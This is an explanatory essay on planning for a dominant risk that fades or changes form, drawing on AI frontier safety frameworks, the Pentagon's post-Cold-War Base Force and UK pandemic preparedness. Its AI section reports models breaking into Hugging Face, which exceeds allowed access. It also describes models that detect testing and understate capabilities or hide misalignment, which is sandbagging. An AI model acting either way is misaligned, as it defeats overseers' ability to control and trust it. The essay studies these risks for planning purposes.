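# How AI safety planning prepares for a dominant risk that declines, changes form or disappears

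## What a dominant risk is and how it can change

A dominant risk is the threat that most shapes an organisation's plans, budget and rules. Organisations rarely prepare for every disaster equally. An army, for example, trains against one likely enemy, and a health service stocks medicines for one disease. The dominant risk may not be the largest threat the organisation faces, because planners sometimes focus on a danger that caused the last catastrophe or one that they know how to measure.

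When a threat changes but the plan does not, planners can keep preparing for a threat that has gone, which wastes money and leaves other dangers uncovered, or they can stand down from a threat that is still there. Guarding against one of these mistakes usually makes the other more likely, since a planner who waits for more proof before closing a programme will also keep some useless programmes open for longer. The problem is old in defence and public health, and has recently become pressing in artificial intelligence (AI), where the companies that build the most capable systems have written their safety rules around a short list of feared harms.

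### How a threat gets into a plan

In an invented river town, the council fears a flood, so it pays for a levee and pumps, hires flood engineers, puts a gauge under the bridge and forbids building below a certain line. Any of these measures can outlast the reason for it. The engineers will keep looking for floods because that is their trade. The council gets a river reading every morning, but nobody tracks the risk of fire by measuring how dry the woods behind the town are.

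The plan also depends on beliefs about the future that perhaps nobody has written down. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), which describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army, calls an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organisation's operations or plans. Dewar's later book of the same title calls such assumptions load-bearing. The town's assumption that floodwater will come from the river is load-bearing, because the levee is in the wrong place if the water comes from somewhere else.

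The harm done by a change in the dominant risk depends partly on how an organisation plans. In threat-based planning, it decides what to build and buy based on one named adversary or hazard. For example, a council might raise its levee above the level of the worst flood on record. In capabilities-based planning, the organisation decides based on what it must be able to do against a range of threats. The council might then buy the means to evacuate 5,000 people in a night, from a flood or a fire. The levee protects better against the expected flood but doesn't help in a fire.

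AI developers set out their plans in frontier safety frameworks, which list severe risks, set capability thresholds for them and state the safeguards that each threshold requires. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a group that tests AI models. The most common threats in these documents are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A model might help people make biological weapons that they could not otherwise make, and it might automate or strengthen cyberattacks. Automating AI research could speed up AI development itself. Several frameworks treat chemical weapons together with biological ones. Google DeepMind's also covers misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend, and those of xAI and the Korean company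 Naver cover loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct or stop a system. The main commitments in most frameworks are conditional. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that finds its model can meaningfully help novices create and use biological or chemical weapons must add security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time.

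At OpenAI, a risk listed in the company's safety framework has recently changed what the company does. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) designated its model Astra as the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels, which obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI had already begun to devote more computing to monitoring after a July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI now also evaluates how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from its models' reasoning and actions, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The effect on staffing is harder to determine from outside. The *Financial Times*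 reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Law can then make a company's own list binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires its signatories to supply frameworks. Companies can still revise these documents. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. But frequent revisions may not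 follow changes in the threat. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time, and that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting legitimately or backing away from its commitments.

### Four ways a threat can change

The first possibility is decline, a real fall in the likelihood or severity of a threat. For example, engineers build a dam upstream of the invented town, and a bad flood that used to happen about once in fifty years now happens about once in five hundred.

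A dominant risk transforms when a threat of the same general kind returns in a form that the plan does not fit. For example, a town that built a levee against river floods could still flood when heavy rain overwhelms its drains, and the levee would then trap the rainwater.

Displacement happens when another threat overtakes the dominant one, which may itself be unchanged. For example, a river may be as dangerous as ever, but if years of drought have dried the woods, a wildfire would do more harm than a flood.

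Apparent decline is the dangerous case, in which a threat seems to fall because people are suppressing it, because they are measuring it badly, or because it has not yet been tested. The town's streets have been dry for twenty years because the pumps run every spring, but a councillor cites the dry streets as a reason to sell the pumps. A silted gauge, or a run of winters with little snow to melt, would mislead the council in the same way.

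The council cannot easily tell these cases apart as they happen, because all four can look like a quiet river for a while. The rarity of floods makes this harder. If the chance of a bad flood is 2% a year and the years are independent, the town will get through ten years without one about 82% of the time. If the chance has fallen to 0.2%, that figure rises to about 98%. Ten dry years are therefore only 1.2 times as likely after a tenfold fall in the danger as after no fall, so they are very weak evidence of a decline. The council would have to wait more than 120 years for dry years alone to favour a real decline by ten to one. In practice it must look at causes, by checking whether there is a dam, whether the pumps are running, and what the gauge can and cannot register.

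People looking at causes tend to inspect the ones they already know about, so they can miss others. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more in practice. Still, a developer that tests only for the dangers on its list is poorly placed to notice displacement and may also miss a transformation.

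A decline in an AI risk can be hard to confirm because a model may be able to work out that it is being tested, and may then understate its harmful capabilities or conceal its misalignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 experts from 13 countries contributed, treats such behaviour as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. So when a newer model scores lower on a test of dangerous behaviour, the developer has to ask whether the behaviour has become rarer or the model has become better at recognising tests. Suppression also makes it hard to tell whether a risk has declined. If a heavily monitored model causes no incidents for six months, the monitoring may be the reason, in which case the good record is a poor argument for switching the monitoring off.

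### Forecasts, scenarios, signposts and hedges

Planners who cannot tell what is happening to a threat may still prepare for more than one possibility by using forecasts and scenarios, which outsiders often confuse. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability that others can later check against events. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a 30% chance of a flood next spring if the dam closes for repairs. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans, usually without assigning it a probability. The UK government's scenarios for AI in 2030 are an example.

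Objecting that a scenario is unlikely therefore often misses its purpose. A council can ask how its plan would fare if the water came from the drains without predicting a cloudburst. Dewar and colleagues make the same distinction when they ask planners to list changes that could happen. They warn that analysts tend to slide into predicting what will happen, which narrows the range of futures to their own best guess. The opposite mistake is also harmful. A vivid scenario can come to feel probable merely because someone has worked it out in detail, even though the exercise has not shown that it is.

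Two further tools connect a scenario to action. A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that shows an assumption is failing. A hedge is an action taken now to limit the loss if an assumption fails.

Dewar and colleagues retell a case from Peter Schwartz's book on strategic planning. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to take gas from the Troll field, and the case for building it assumed that gas prices would stay at the level of the past decade. An informal agreement that European countries would open no more than 35% of their oil and gas markets to the Soviet Union helped to keep prices there. Shell's planners wrote a scenario called the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union restructured its economy, opened up to the West and the limit ended. They then asked who might lead such a change, and considered candidates including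 Mikhail Gorbachev and an economist, Abel Aganbegyan. Shell had its signpost when Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow in 1985 as his chief economic adviser. The story is a little too neat and comes second-hand, and Dewar and colleagues had to presume that Shell responded as it had rehearsed. It is therefore more useful as an illustration of how the tools fit together than as evidence that they work.

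Dewar and colleagues say a signpost should be both unambiguous and genuine, but few events are both. A single flooded cellar may only mean a blocked drain, and a military opponent may deliberately send false messages. Planners often have to decide in advance how many weak signs pointing the same way will count as a clear one.

To design a hedge, planners treat a plausible failure as certain and work out what they would then wish they had done. Some of those measures may be worth taking anyway. Researchers at RAND are looking for such "no regret" investments for advanced AI, which would benefit societies whether or not a new risk appears. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* also reports a common finding across this work, that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. This matters when deciding whether to close a programme, because one that takes years to rebuild will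 not be available when the threat returns.

### When to stand down

The town can compare what the flood programme costs with the loss it prevents. In an example with invented numbers, the programme costs 4 units a year and halves the expected loss, which is the probability of a bad flood multiplied by the loss it would cause. A bad flood would cause a loss of 1,000 units. While the chance of one is 2% a year, the expected loss is 20 units a year and the programme saves 10, well above its cost. After the dam opens, the chance falls to 0.2% and the expected loss to 2 units a year. The programme then saves only 1 unit a year, so closing it would leave the town 3 units a year better off.

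The old danger could return, however, because dams can fail or silt up. Suppose that rebuilding the programme takes three years, costs as much per year as running it and gives no protection meanwhile. When the chance of a flood goes back to 2%, a town that closed its programme will pay the same 4 units a year as a town that kept it, but will also go without 10 units of protection a year for three years, a loss of 30 units each time the threat returns. Since closing gains only 3 units a year, it is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a return is below about 10%.

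The council can also take a middle course and hedge. Suppose that for 1 unit a year it can keep a few engineers and the plans for the pumps. They give no protection by themselves but cut the rebuilding time from three years to one.

| Choice once the chance has fallen to 0.2% | Yearly gain, compared with running in full | Cost of each return, compared with running in full | Best choice if the yearly chance of a return is |
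|---|---|---|---|
| Run in full | 0 | 0 | above 20% |
| Keep a core | 2 | 10 | between 5% and 20% |
| Close | 3 | 30 | below 5% |

The calculation assumes that the council knows the chance of a return, that this chance is constant, and that the danger comes back at exactly its old level. It gives a unit in ten years the same weight as a unit today. It also treats a 2% chance of losing 1,000 units as no worse than a certain loss of 20, which is a mistake for any town that a single flood would bankrupt.

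The sum leaves out two things that weigh especially heavily against closing the programme. First, the council may not notice at once that the risk has returned. If it takes two years to notice, it loses another 6 units in each of them (10 of protection, less the 4 it is not spending). That brings the total loss from a return to 42 units, so outright closure beats running in full only if the yearly chance of a return is below about 7%. Second, the decline may not be real. If the chance of a flood is still 2% and only the gauge has changed, closing the programme loses 6 units a year instead of gaining 3. Even leaving aside returns and rebuilding, the council should be more than two-thirds sure that the decline is real before it closes anything.

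AI developers could not do this calculation from their frameworks alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these typically contain no explicit numerical risk thresholds. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, found that even the fuller versions published since then sometimes lack them. Rebuilding time is easier to establish, because an organisation can find out for itself how long it takes to hire people and test equipment. Rebuilding time can also matter as much as the size of the threat. If the town could rebuild in one year at no extra cost, closing would be better than running in full for any yearly chance of a return up to 30%.

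## American defence planning after the Soviet threat

For four decades the dominant risk in American defence planning was a global war with the Soviet Union. The United States kept large forces overseas to deter that war and to fight it if deterrence failed. When the threat began to fade in the late 1980s, the Pentagon had to decide how far and how fast it could reduce its forces, without knowing whether the change would last.

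*The Development of the Base Force* (Jaffe, 1993), by a Pentagon historian, is the fullest record of what happened. It draws on the Joint Staff's papers and interviews with the people involved. General Colin Powell, who drove the changes, wrote the foreword, and the account favours his view. *Strategy, Forces and Budgets* (Snider, 1993) provides a check by reconstructing the same decisions from Snider's own interviews.

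### Planning around one war

From the late 1970s, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which houses the Pentagon's civilian leadership, used a single scenario to decide how large American forces should be. In that scenario, a Soviet invasion of Iran grows into a global war.

Doubts about the scenario grew out of a technical objection by the Army's chief of staff. In June 1986 he challenged the assumption that American mobilisation would begin only when fighting did, because intelligence analysts expected about two weeks' warning of an attack in Europe. The Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, accepted his point. But analysts expected a month's warning of a Soviet move into Iran, and with war looming in Europe, the United States was unlikely to send its forces to the Gulf first and then divert them soon afterwards.

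Joint Staff planners wanted to replace the Soviet scenario for the Gulf with an Iraqi attack into the Arabian Peninsula. Paul Wolfowitz, the under secretary for policy, had helped to introduce the Soviet scenario and wanted to keep the emphasis on the Soviet Union. The dispute delayed the Defense Department's planning guidance until January 1990, when the two sides settled on an Iraqi attack with Soviet air cover. Six months later, Iraq invaded Kuwait without Soviet help. In the Gulf, at least, another threat was already replacing the Soviet one while officials were still arguing about the Soviet threat's decline.

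### How the Base Force came about

George Lee Butler, a general in the Joint Staff's planning directorate, was one of the officers who saw the change early. While preparing a lecture in May 1988, he concluded that the Cold War was over. He first expected the shift in world power to take a decade, but that autumn he visited the Soviet Union, found it in worse condition than he had realised, and decided the shift would come sooner.

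Budget analysts on the same staff were also preparing for cuts, mainly because they expected funding to shrink. After talking to congressional staff, they forecast that defence funding would fall by about 25% in real terms over five years, while the Secretary's office projected 10%. In October 1988 they began a secretive "Quiet Study" of what to cut. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not act on it. He believed that offering to cut forces before the President had changed the strategy would invite deeper cuts.

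Powell succeeded Crowe in October 1989. As Ronald Reagan's national security adviser he had met the Soviet leaders, and by 1988 he thought the changes in the Soviet Union were fundamental. On 6 November 1989, three days before the Berlin Wall opened, he gave his staff notes on the world he expected by 1994. The Soviet Union would be a federation or commonwealth with a defensive posture, a military budget 40% smaller and forces half the size. The Warsaw Pact, its military alliance, would be gone, and Germany would be reunified. The United States would have six months' warning of a war in Europe. By August 1990 he was telling commanders that developments he had expected to take years had already happened.

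Powell developed these notes into the Base Force, his name for the smallest force with which the United States could remain a superpower. It would have 1.6 million people on active duty instead of 2.1 million, a cut of about 24%. Snider lists the planned reductions in units and equipment, which varied widely.

| | 1990 | Planned for 1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army divisions, active and reserve | 28 | 18 | −36% |
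| Strategic bombers | 268 | 181 | −32% |
| Tactical fighter wings, active and reserve | 36 | 26 | −28% |
| Battle force ships | 545 | 451 | −17% |
| Aircraft carriers | 13 | 12 | −8% |

The service chiefs resisted. General Carl Vuono of the Army thought the numbers too low and warned that rapid cuts would "fracture" the force. General Alfred Gray argued that geography had determined the size of his Marine Corps, so a weaker Soviet Union was no reason to shrink it. He held out longest and won 9,000 more marines than Powell had planned. Admiral Carlisle Trost of the Navy had visited the Soviet Union in October 1989 and seen work continuing on carriers and submarines. In Jaffe's history, the Air Force chief strongly opposed the plan until Powell strengthened the bomber force, but Snider found that the service basically supported it and could have accepted a 40% cut in conventional forces over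 seven or eight years.

Snider attributes part of the resistance to habits of perception formed in the Cold War. But the chiefs also had reason to object, because Powell's plan depended on favourable trends continuing, and nobody in early 1990 could be sure they would.

When Powell put his case on 14 November 1989, Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, also doubted that the Soviet threat had fallen so far, but he let Powell continue and sent him to brief President George H. W. Bush the next day. Wolfowitz's office then considered three possible futures, which were peaceful competition, a troubled Third World and a turbulent Soviet Union. It recommended a force almost identical to Powell's for the first, which was the most likely, and showed how the Pentagon could halt the cuts if either of the others came about. Wolfowitz wanted to reach the new level in 1997 rather than 1994, partly because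 a slower reduction would be easier to reverse.

Cheney endorsed the plan in June 1990. An editor's note to *The Base Force* (Jaffe, 2000), a magazine abridgement of the history, states that he did so only once he was convinced that he could reverse the drawdown. The full history makes the weaker claim that the alternative futures gave Cheney "greater confidence" that the force was large enough and that he could justify it. He was also under political pressure to agree, because Congress was attacking him for a budget that did not reflect events in Europe. Reversibility probably mattered to him, but it was not his only reason.

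Bush announced the new strategy on 2 August 1990, hours after Iraq attacked Kuwait. Cheney ordered the services to carry it out that November, and Congress received the detailed force levels in February 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of that year, after the Pentagon had made its main decisions.

### Capabilities in place of threats

Powell also wanted to change how the Pentagon justified its forces. In February 1990 two senior commanders asked for a strategy built on what each regional command needed for its operations. Powell refused, and he also argued that threat-based analysis would no longer work because nobody could predict where the United States might have to fight. He wanted planners to ask what forces the country needed to carry out its responsibilities as a superpower. General John Chain, who commanded the nuclear bombers and missiles, supported him, arguing that the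 country had cut its forces before when a particular threat disappeared and had then been unprepared for the next aggressor.

Tritten's *America Promises to Come Back* (1991) describes a change related to capabilities-based planning, from preparing for the worst case to preparing for the most likely one. The Joint Staff set out what the United States should be able to do in each region of the world, then checked whether the proposed forces could win wars there that did not involve the Soviet Union. Nuclear forces were an exception, because planners still measured them against the Soviet arsenal.

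Colonel Montgomery Meigs did the regional analysis under a ceiling of roughly 1.5 million active personnel, and budget analysts had already matched the force to the money they expected. He could adjust the mix of forces, but he was mostly testing a total that others had chosen, so his analysis was only partly independent.

Capabilities-based planning also appealed to the military because it could justify programmes without relying on the Soviet threat. Powell had told Army leaders in May 1989 that the public saw less of a threat and would be reluctant to pay for forces to meet it, so the services needed other grounds for their programmes. "What a superpower needs" would remain a justification even if the Soviet Union declined further. Planning on this basis protects a country against cutting its forces too far, but it also makes it harder to notice when the country is keeping more than it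 needs, because a requirement that isn't tied to a named threat has no obvious point at which it ends.

Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, made this objection in 1992. He called the Base Force "defense by subtraction" and argued that taxpayers would want to see a clear link between forces and threats. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Base Force Meets Option C* (1992) sets out his alternative. Aspin counted Iraq's military before the Gulf War as one unit of threat and scored other countries against it. North Korea scored 0.6 on land and 2.6 in the air. He then used the force that had "mattered" against Iraq as a building block and added enough for a conflict in Korea and a smaller one on the scale of the 1989 invasion of Panama. His preferred option would have cut another 233,000 people from the Base Force and saved $48 billion over five years.

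Aspin's arithmetic was easy to follow but relied heavily on the Gulf War. His scale counted the size and composition of forces but ignored their quality. His building block also contained only 24 Air Force fighter squadrons. According to General Merrill McPeak, the Air Force chief, the United States had sent 33 to the war and its allies had sent the equivalent of another 24. Aspin answered that the Pentagon's own classified scenarios showed his force could do the job. The magazine, published by an association of Air Force supporters, was not neutral, but it made a useful point against precise threat calculations in general: the war had taken a third more fighters than planning guidance had allowed for a major regional conflict. It also noted that military planners routinely use threat-based calculations themselves, so the two methods differed less in practice than in speeches.

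### Was the plan obsolete on arrival?

After the Soviet Union dissolved, critics called the Base Force obsolete because it had been designed while the Soviet Union still existed. At a hearing in March 1992, Senator Carl Levin doubted that the Pentagon's 1990 plans had allowed for a collapse that came a year later. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Powell offered to show the senators two-year-old charts showing an expected 50% cut in Soviet forces and a 40% fall in Soviet military industry. He said that the Soviet Union might have disappeared, but the forces in that part of the world had not yet shrunk by half. His notes from November 1989 contain very similar figures, so he had a good answer to the charge that he had not foreseen the decline.

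Kaufmann (1992), in *Assessing the Base Force*, called the Base Force a "scaled-down relic of the cold war" and thought that further cuts could save about $200 billion over five years without serious risk. He calculated that the force would cost 27% less in real terms in 1997 than in 1990, although containing the Soviet Union had taken more than 50% of the defence budget during the Cold War. On those figures, the country would recover only about half of what it had spent on containment. This comparison probably overstates the possible savings, because forces bought to contain the Soviet Union had other uses, as the war with Iraq had just shown. Still, the Pentagon was defending the same numbers after the Soviet Union collapsed as it had before.

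According to GAO's *Force Structure* (1993), a review by Congress's audit agency, it did so because it believed it had already accounted for the changes abroad. GAO found that the size of the force depended on assumptions about national interests, potential threats, likely contingencies, military doctrine and acceptable risk. With few immediate military threats, it was unclear how the United States should compare itself with other major nations. Better intelligence about Russia could correct only one of those assumptions. Two people who agreed entirely about Russia could still want forces of very different sizes if one would accept more risk. GAO also considered the Base Force adaptable enough to reshape.

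After Bill Clinton took office in 1993, his administration's review cut another 300,000 troops, two Army divisions, six Air Force wings and 150 warships, according to the editor's note to Jaffe's abridgement. Aspin had proposed cutting fewer people and ships than that, but more divisions and wings. Powell had meant the Base Force to be a minimum, though he had recognised as early as August 1990 that budget pressure was turning it into a maximum. The later cuts are evidence of what Washington was willing to pay for, but they don't show that the smaller force was safe.

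### Testing the assumption of a lasting Soviet threat

RAND developed assumption-based planning in the same years, after the Army's long-range planners had relied on extrapolating current trends. Dewar and colleagues argued that trends lose predictive power when the future is very uncertain. Their method starts with an existing plan and has five steps, which can be applied in hindsight to the American plans of the mid-1980s.

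The first step is to find the load-bearing assumptions. The planner takes a choice in the plan and asks what must be true for it to be right. RAND's team found 23 assumptions in a draft of Army doctrine this way, eight of them implicit. One choice to examine in the Cold War plan is the permanent stationing of large forces in Europe. It made sense if the Soviet Union had the means to attack, might decide to, and could do so at about two weeks' notice. The quarrel over the Base Force arose partly because Trost was looking at Soviet ships, which were evidence of means, while Powell was judging what Soviet leaders intended.

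Next, planners identify which assumptions could fail during the plan's period. To list plausible changes without just extending current trends, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army was now for. From these questions, RAND learned which changes the experts thought possible, such as the United Nations replacing the United States as world policeman.

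If the list of assumptions grows too long, planners may drop those with the least risk, which Dewar and colleagues define roughly as an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing. They acknowledge that the disappearance of the threat in Europe once looked unlikely enough to be a candidate for deletion. A planner in 1985 who gave it a tiny probability could have deleted the event that was about to overturn the plan. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to resist such pruning, but the method cannot correct a badly mistaken sense of what is plausible.

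The third step is to choose signposts. A Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe would have been a good one, because troops back in the Soviet Union could not attack West Germany at two weeks' notice, whatever their leaders intended. Conciliatory speeches from Moscow were much weaker evidence. Once the plan had changed, the Pentagon needed signposts for the threat's return. Butler had brought planners and intelligence analysts together from April 1989 to rethink what counted as warning. In the spring of 1990 the analysts shifted their attention from Warsaw Pact military preparations to any political decision in Moscow to rearm. Such a decision would come before tank movements, leaving more time to respond, but it would also be easier to hide or misread.

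Planners then look for shaping actions, which either prevent an assumption from failing or help it to fail. Dewar's later book distinguishes these from hedges using the example of someone with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedge. The United States wanted the assumption of a Soviet threat to fail, so its arms control negotiations were shaping actions. Snider reports that the administration's 1989 strategy review linked American reductions to completed agreements on nuclear and conventional forces, to reassure both sides. An agreement would also have made a Soviet decline harder to reverse.

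The last step is to hedge, which the Pentagon did through reconstitution, the ability to raise, train and equip new forces if a global threat returned. The Pentagon would start with cadre units, which keep a core of experienced people and fill up in an emergency, and would restart large-scale arms production. As Snider points out, reconstitution also had the domestic purpose of giving a mission to the large and politically influential reserve forces, which Congress was protecting from cuts.

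Reconstitution itself depended on an assumption about warning time. Tritten reports that the strategy relied on two years' warning of a global war centred on Europe, because intelligence agencies believed that the Soviet Union would need at least one to two years to rebuild its capacity for one. The United States would have to notice the Soviet effort, decide to respond and complete its own rebuilding within that time. Tritten considered the ability of intelligence agencies and industry to meet these demands critical to the strategy, although he thought that it might still be useful if industry fell short. Industry would clearly fall short for some equipment. Admiral Frank Kelso, Trost's successor, told his colleagues in August 1990 that the first ship of a new class took ten years to design and build. Two years' warning might be enough to fill out a cadre division, but the Navy would have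 to fight with ships that it had already built or designed.

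## British pandemic planning and the assumption of influenza

UK risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk from 2005 until the eve of the Covid-19 pandemic. That risk has not faded, unlike the Soviet threat, which faded while the Pentagon was still planning for it. But the threat took a different form in 2020, when a coronavirus reached Britain, and ministers virtually abandoned the influenza strategy as soon as they needed a pandemic strategy.

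Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report*, the first volume from the public inquiry she chairs, that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Her evidence supports a harsher conclusion, because some of the plan's worst faults would also have done harm in an influenza pandemic.

### Setting the worst case

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, wrote the national risk assessments that departments and local services used to decide what to prepare for. The Secretariat could not describe every possible emergency, so it grouped similar risks and represented each group by one "reasonable worst-case scenario". This was a challenging but plausible version of the event, with estimates of its likelihood and harm.

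Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response to the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10, worried that people would read these scenarios as predictions, which the Secretariat did not intend. Her concern was reasonable. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first-day briefing put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year and the deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000. Officials had derived the 3% from the three pandemics of the twentieth century, so it covered pandemics of any severity. A minister could easily have taken the briefing to mean a 3% chance of 750,000 deaths.

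The health department wrote only two scenarios for infectious diseases in people, one for pandemic influenza and one for an outbreak of some other new infection. It modelled the second on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread internationally in 2002 and 2003. In the figures below, casualties are people who are harmed but survive.

| Year of assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Other new infections: deaths | Other new infections: casualties |
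|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 50% of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million (50%) | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million (50%) | 200 | 2,000 |

The influenza figures are based on the assumptions that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die. The department based its figures for other infections on an outbreak like SARS, which it adopted as its worst case, although an expert committee had advised it in February 2013 that such an outbreak was "likely" and "probable". The committee had added that it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that.

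Officials also made opposite assumptions about the response to each disease. They calculated influenza deaths as if nobody would take countermeasures, because they could not predict how well these would work against an unknown strain. In 2019 they assumed that basic contact tracing would control an outbreak of a new infection, and Hallett infers from the similar figures that they had assumed much the same in 2014 and 2016. So the gap between 820,000 deaths from influenza and 200 from a new infection partly reflects what officials expected the health service to do. Neither scenario covered what arrived in 2020, a new non-influenza virus that spread too widely for a small tracing team to control.

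### Planning to cope

The UK's only pandemic strategy, which the health department published in 2011, rested on the same influenza assumptions. It aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. The department thought it almost certainly impossible to contain a new virus, either where it emerged or when it arrived in Britain, and doubted that local measures would even buy time. Under the strategy, the government would advise people on hygiene and close contacts, and encourage anyone who was well to carry on as normal.

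A separate NHS programme for rare and dangerous infections routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them. Nobody prepared to do this on a national scale, because the official scenarios assumed that outbreaks of those infections would stay small and that influenza could not be contained. Hallett left stockpiles of protective equipment to a later volume, but she singled out the lack of a testing and tracing system that could expand in an emergency.

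Exercises did little to correct the strategy, because nobody updated it. It included no lessons from any exercise after 2011, or from other countries' experience of Ebola and the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh", meaning minor changes. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, told the inquiry that documents like this should carry an expiry date.

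Hancock argued that planning to live with the effects of a pandemic, instead of preventing them, was a much bigger mistake than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had an obvious interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, and he had been in charge of it for 18 months before Covid-19 arrived. Still, his argument is a good one. If a severe influenza had come instead and the strategy had worked as intended, up to 837,500 people in a population of 67 million would have died, on the planners' assumptions. The planners' pessimism about stopping the spread had a better basis for influenza, which usually passes from one person to the next within a few days and so leaves contact tracers little time. But it is hard to believe that any government would have accepted deaths on that scale without trying to slow the spread, and it would have had no plan for doing so.

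Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, only "half" agreed with this criticism. He accepted that the government had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but he also thought it sensible to have a practical plan for when everything else fails.

Because the worst case left out countermeasures, its death toll would not fall however much the government invested in preventing infection, so ministers also could not use the risk assessment to judge the value of prevention. Sir Mark Walport, chief scientific adviser from 2013 to 2017, wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, in October 2013 that officials used the assessment fairly effectively to handle emergencies but inconsistently to prevent them. He raised the neglect of prevention twice more in 2014, and told the inquiry he had been "beginning to sound like a broken record".

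### What else the risk assessments left out

Hallett found five flaws in British risk assessment. Two were reliance on a single scenario and neglect of prevention. The other three concerned knock-on effects, vulnerable people and the country's actual capabilities.

Officials mostly assessed emergencies one at a time, although one emergency can set off another and the response can also do damage. The economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown, and two years later a government board acknowledged that nobody had fully assessed the risks of such measures. In July 2019, Vallance wrote to Katharine Hammond, the head of the Secretariat, that the national assessment did not capture well enough how risks amplify one another. She agreed this was worth exploring, but the pandemic began within months.

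The Treasury had no plan for a pandemic either. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western treasury had planned for a whole population to stay at home for months. A senior Treasury official said the department did not have the staff to plan in detail for every contingency. Hallett accepted that a rigid plan would have been of little use, but thought the Treasury could have worked out a range of economic options in advance. Ministers had to improvise because they had neither these options nor any guidelines on when to impose a lockdown or what it should achieve.

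Population averages also hid who was most likely to die. Walport described risk as a combination of the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. Planners paid some attention to age and existing illness but much less to poverty, ethnicity and other social conditions that made people more likely to fall ill or to suffer from the restrictions. In February 2018 the board that oversaw influenza planning recognised that it needed to clarify who counted as vulnerable in a pandemic, but too little action followed.

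The last flaw was that the risk assessment was poorly connected to what the country could do. Hallett recommends that planners identify a threat, build the capabilities to meet it, and then recalculate the threat in light of those capabilities. The same virus poses a smaller risk to a country that can test and trace at scale. If British officials had done this for a new respiratory infection, they would have had to ask how many contacts their tracers could follow, and so at what point they could no longer assume an outbreak would stay small.

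### Could planners have foreseen it?

SARS and MERS had made a larger coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. Hallett therefore rejected several government departments' evidence to the inquiry that the pandemic was a "black swan", an event too far beyond experience for anyone to have foreseen.

The Secretariat's own rules support her. In 2014 and 2016 it excluded any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years, or roughly one event in 100,000 years. Two new coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks within about ten years of each other, so nobody could have been confident that a coronavirus pandemic was that rare. Officials could have included one under this rule, but they left it out because they assumed that influenza was representative enough of all pandemics.

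They may also have believed that another plan covered the gap. Between 2008 and 2019 the national assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for this plan but never received it. The only plans she saw for SARS or MERS were interim ones by individual health agencies, from 2003 and 2014, and she was not convinced that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

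Hine, Walport and Vallance warned about method, and none of them predicted a coronavirus pandemic in those warnings. This weakens the charge that ministers ignored a clear alarm. But the committee had identified a gap in knowledge in its 2013 caveat, and planners could have written a scenario to cover that gap without making a prediction.

Other parts of the verdict rely more on hindsight. Experts across the West advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Hallett thinks it still is. An international index in 2019 ranked the UK among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Hammond said that the Secretariat lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. Writing one more scenario would have cost little, but preparing for it could have been expensive, and ministers in 2014 would have had to pay for mass testing for a disease that did not yet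 exist. Ministers are also harder to blame for not planning a national lockdown, which, according to Osborne, nobody had thought possible until China imposed one.

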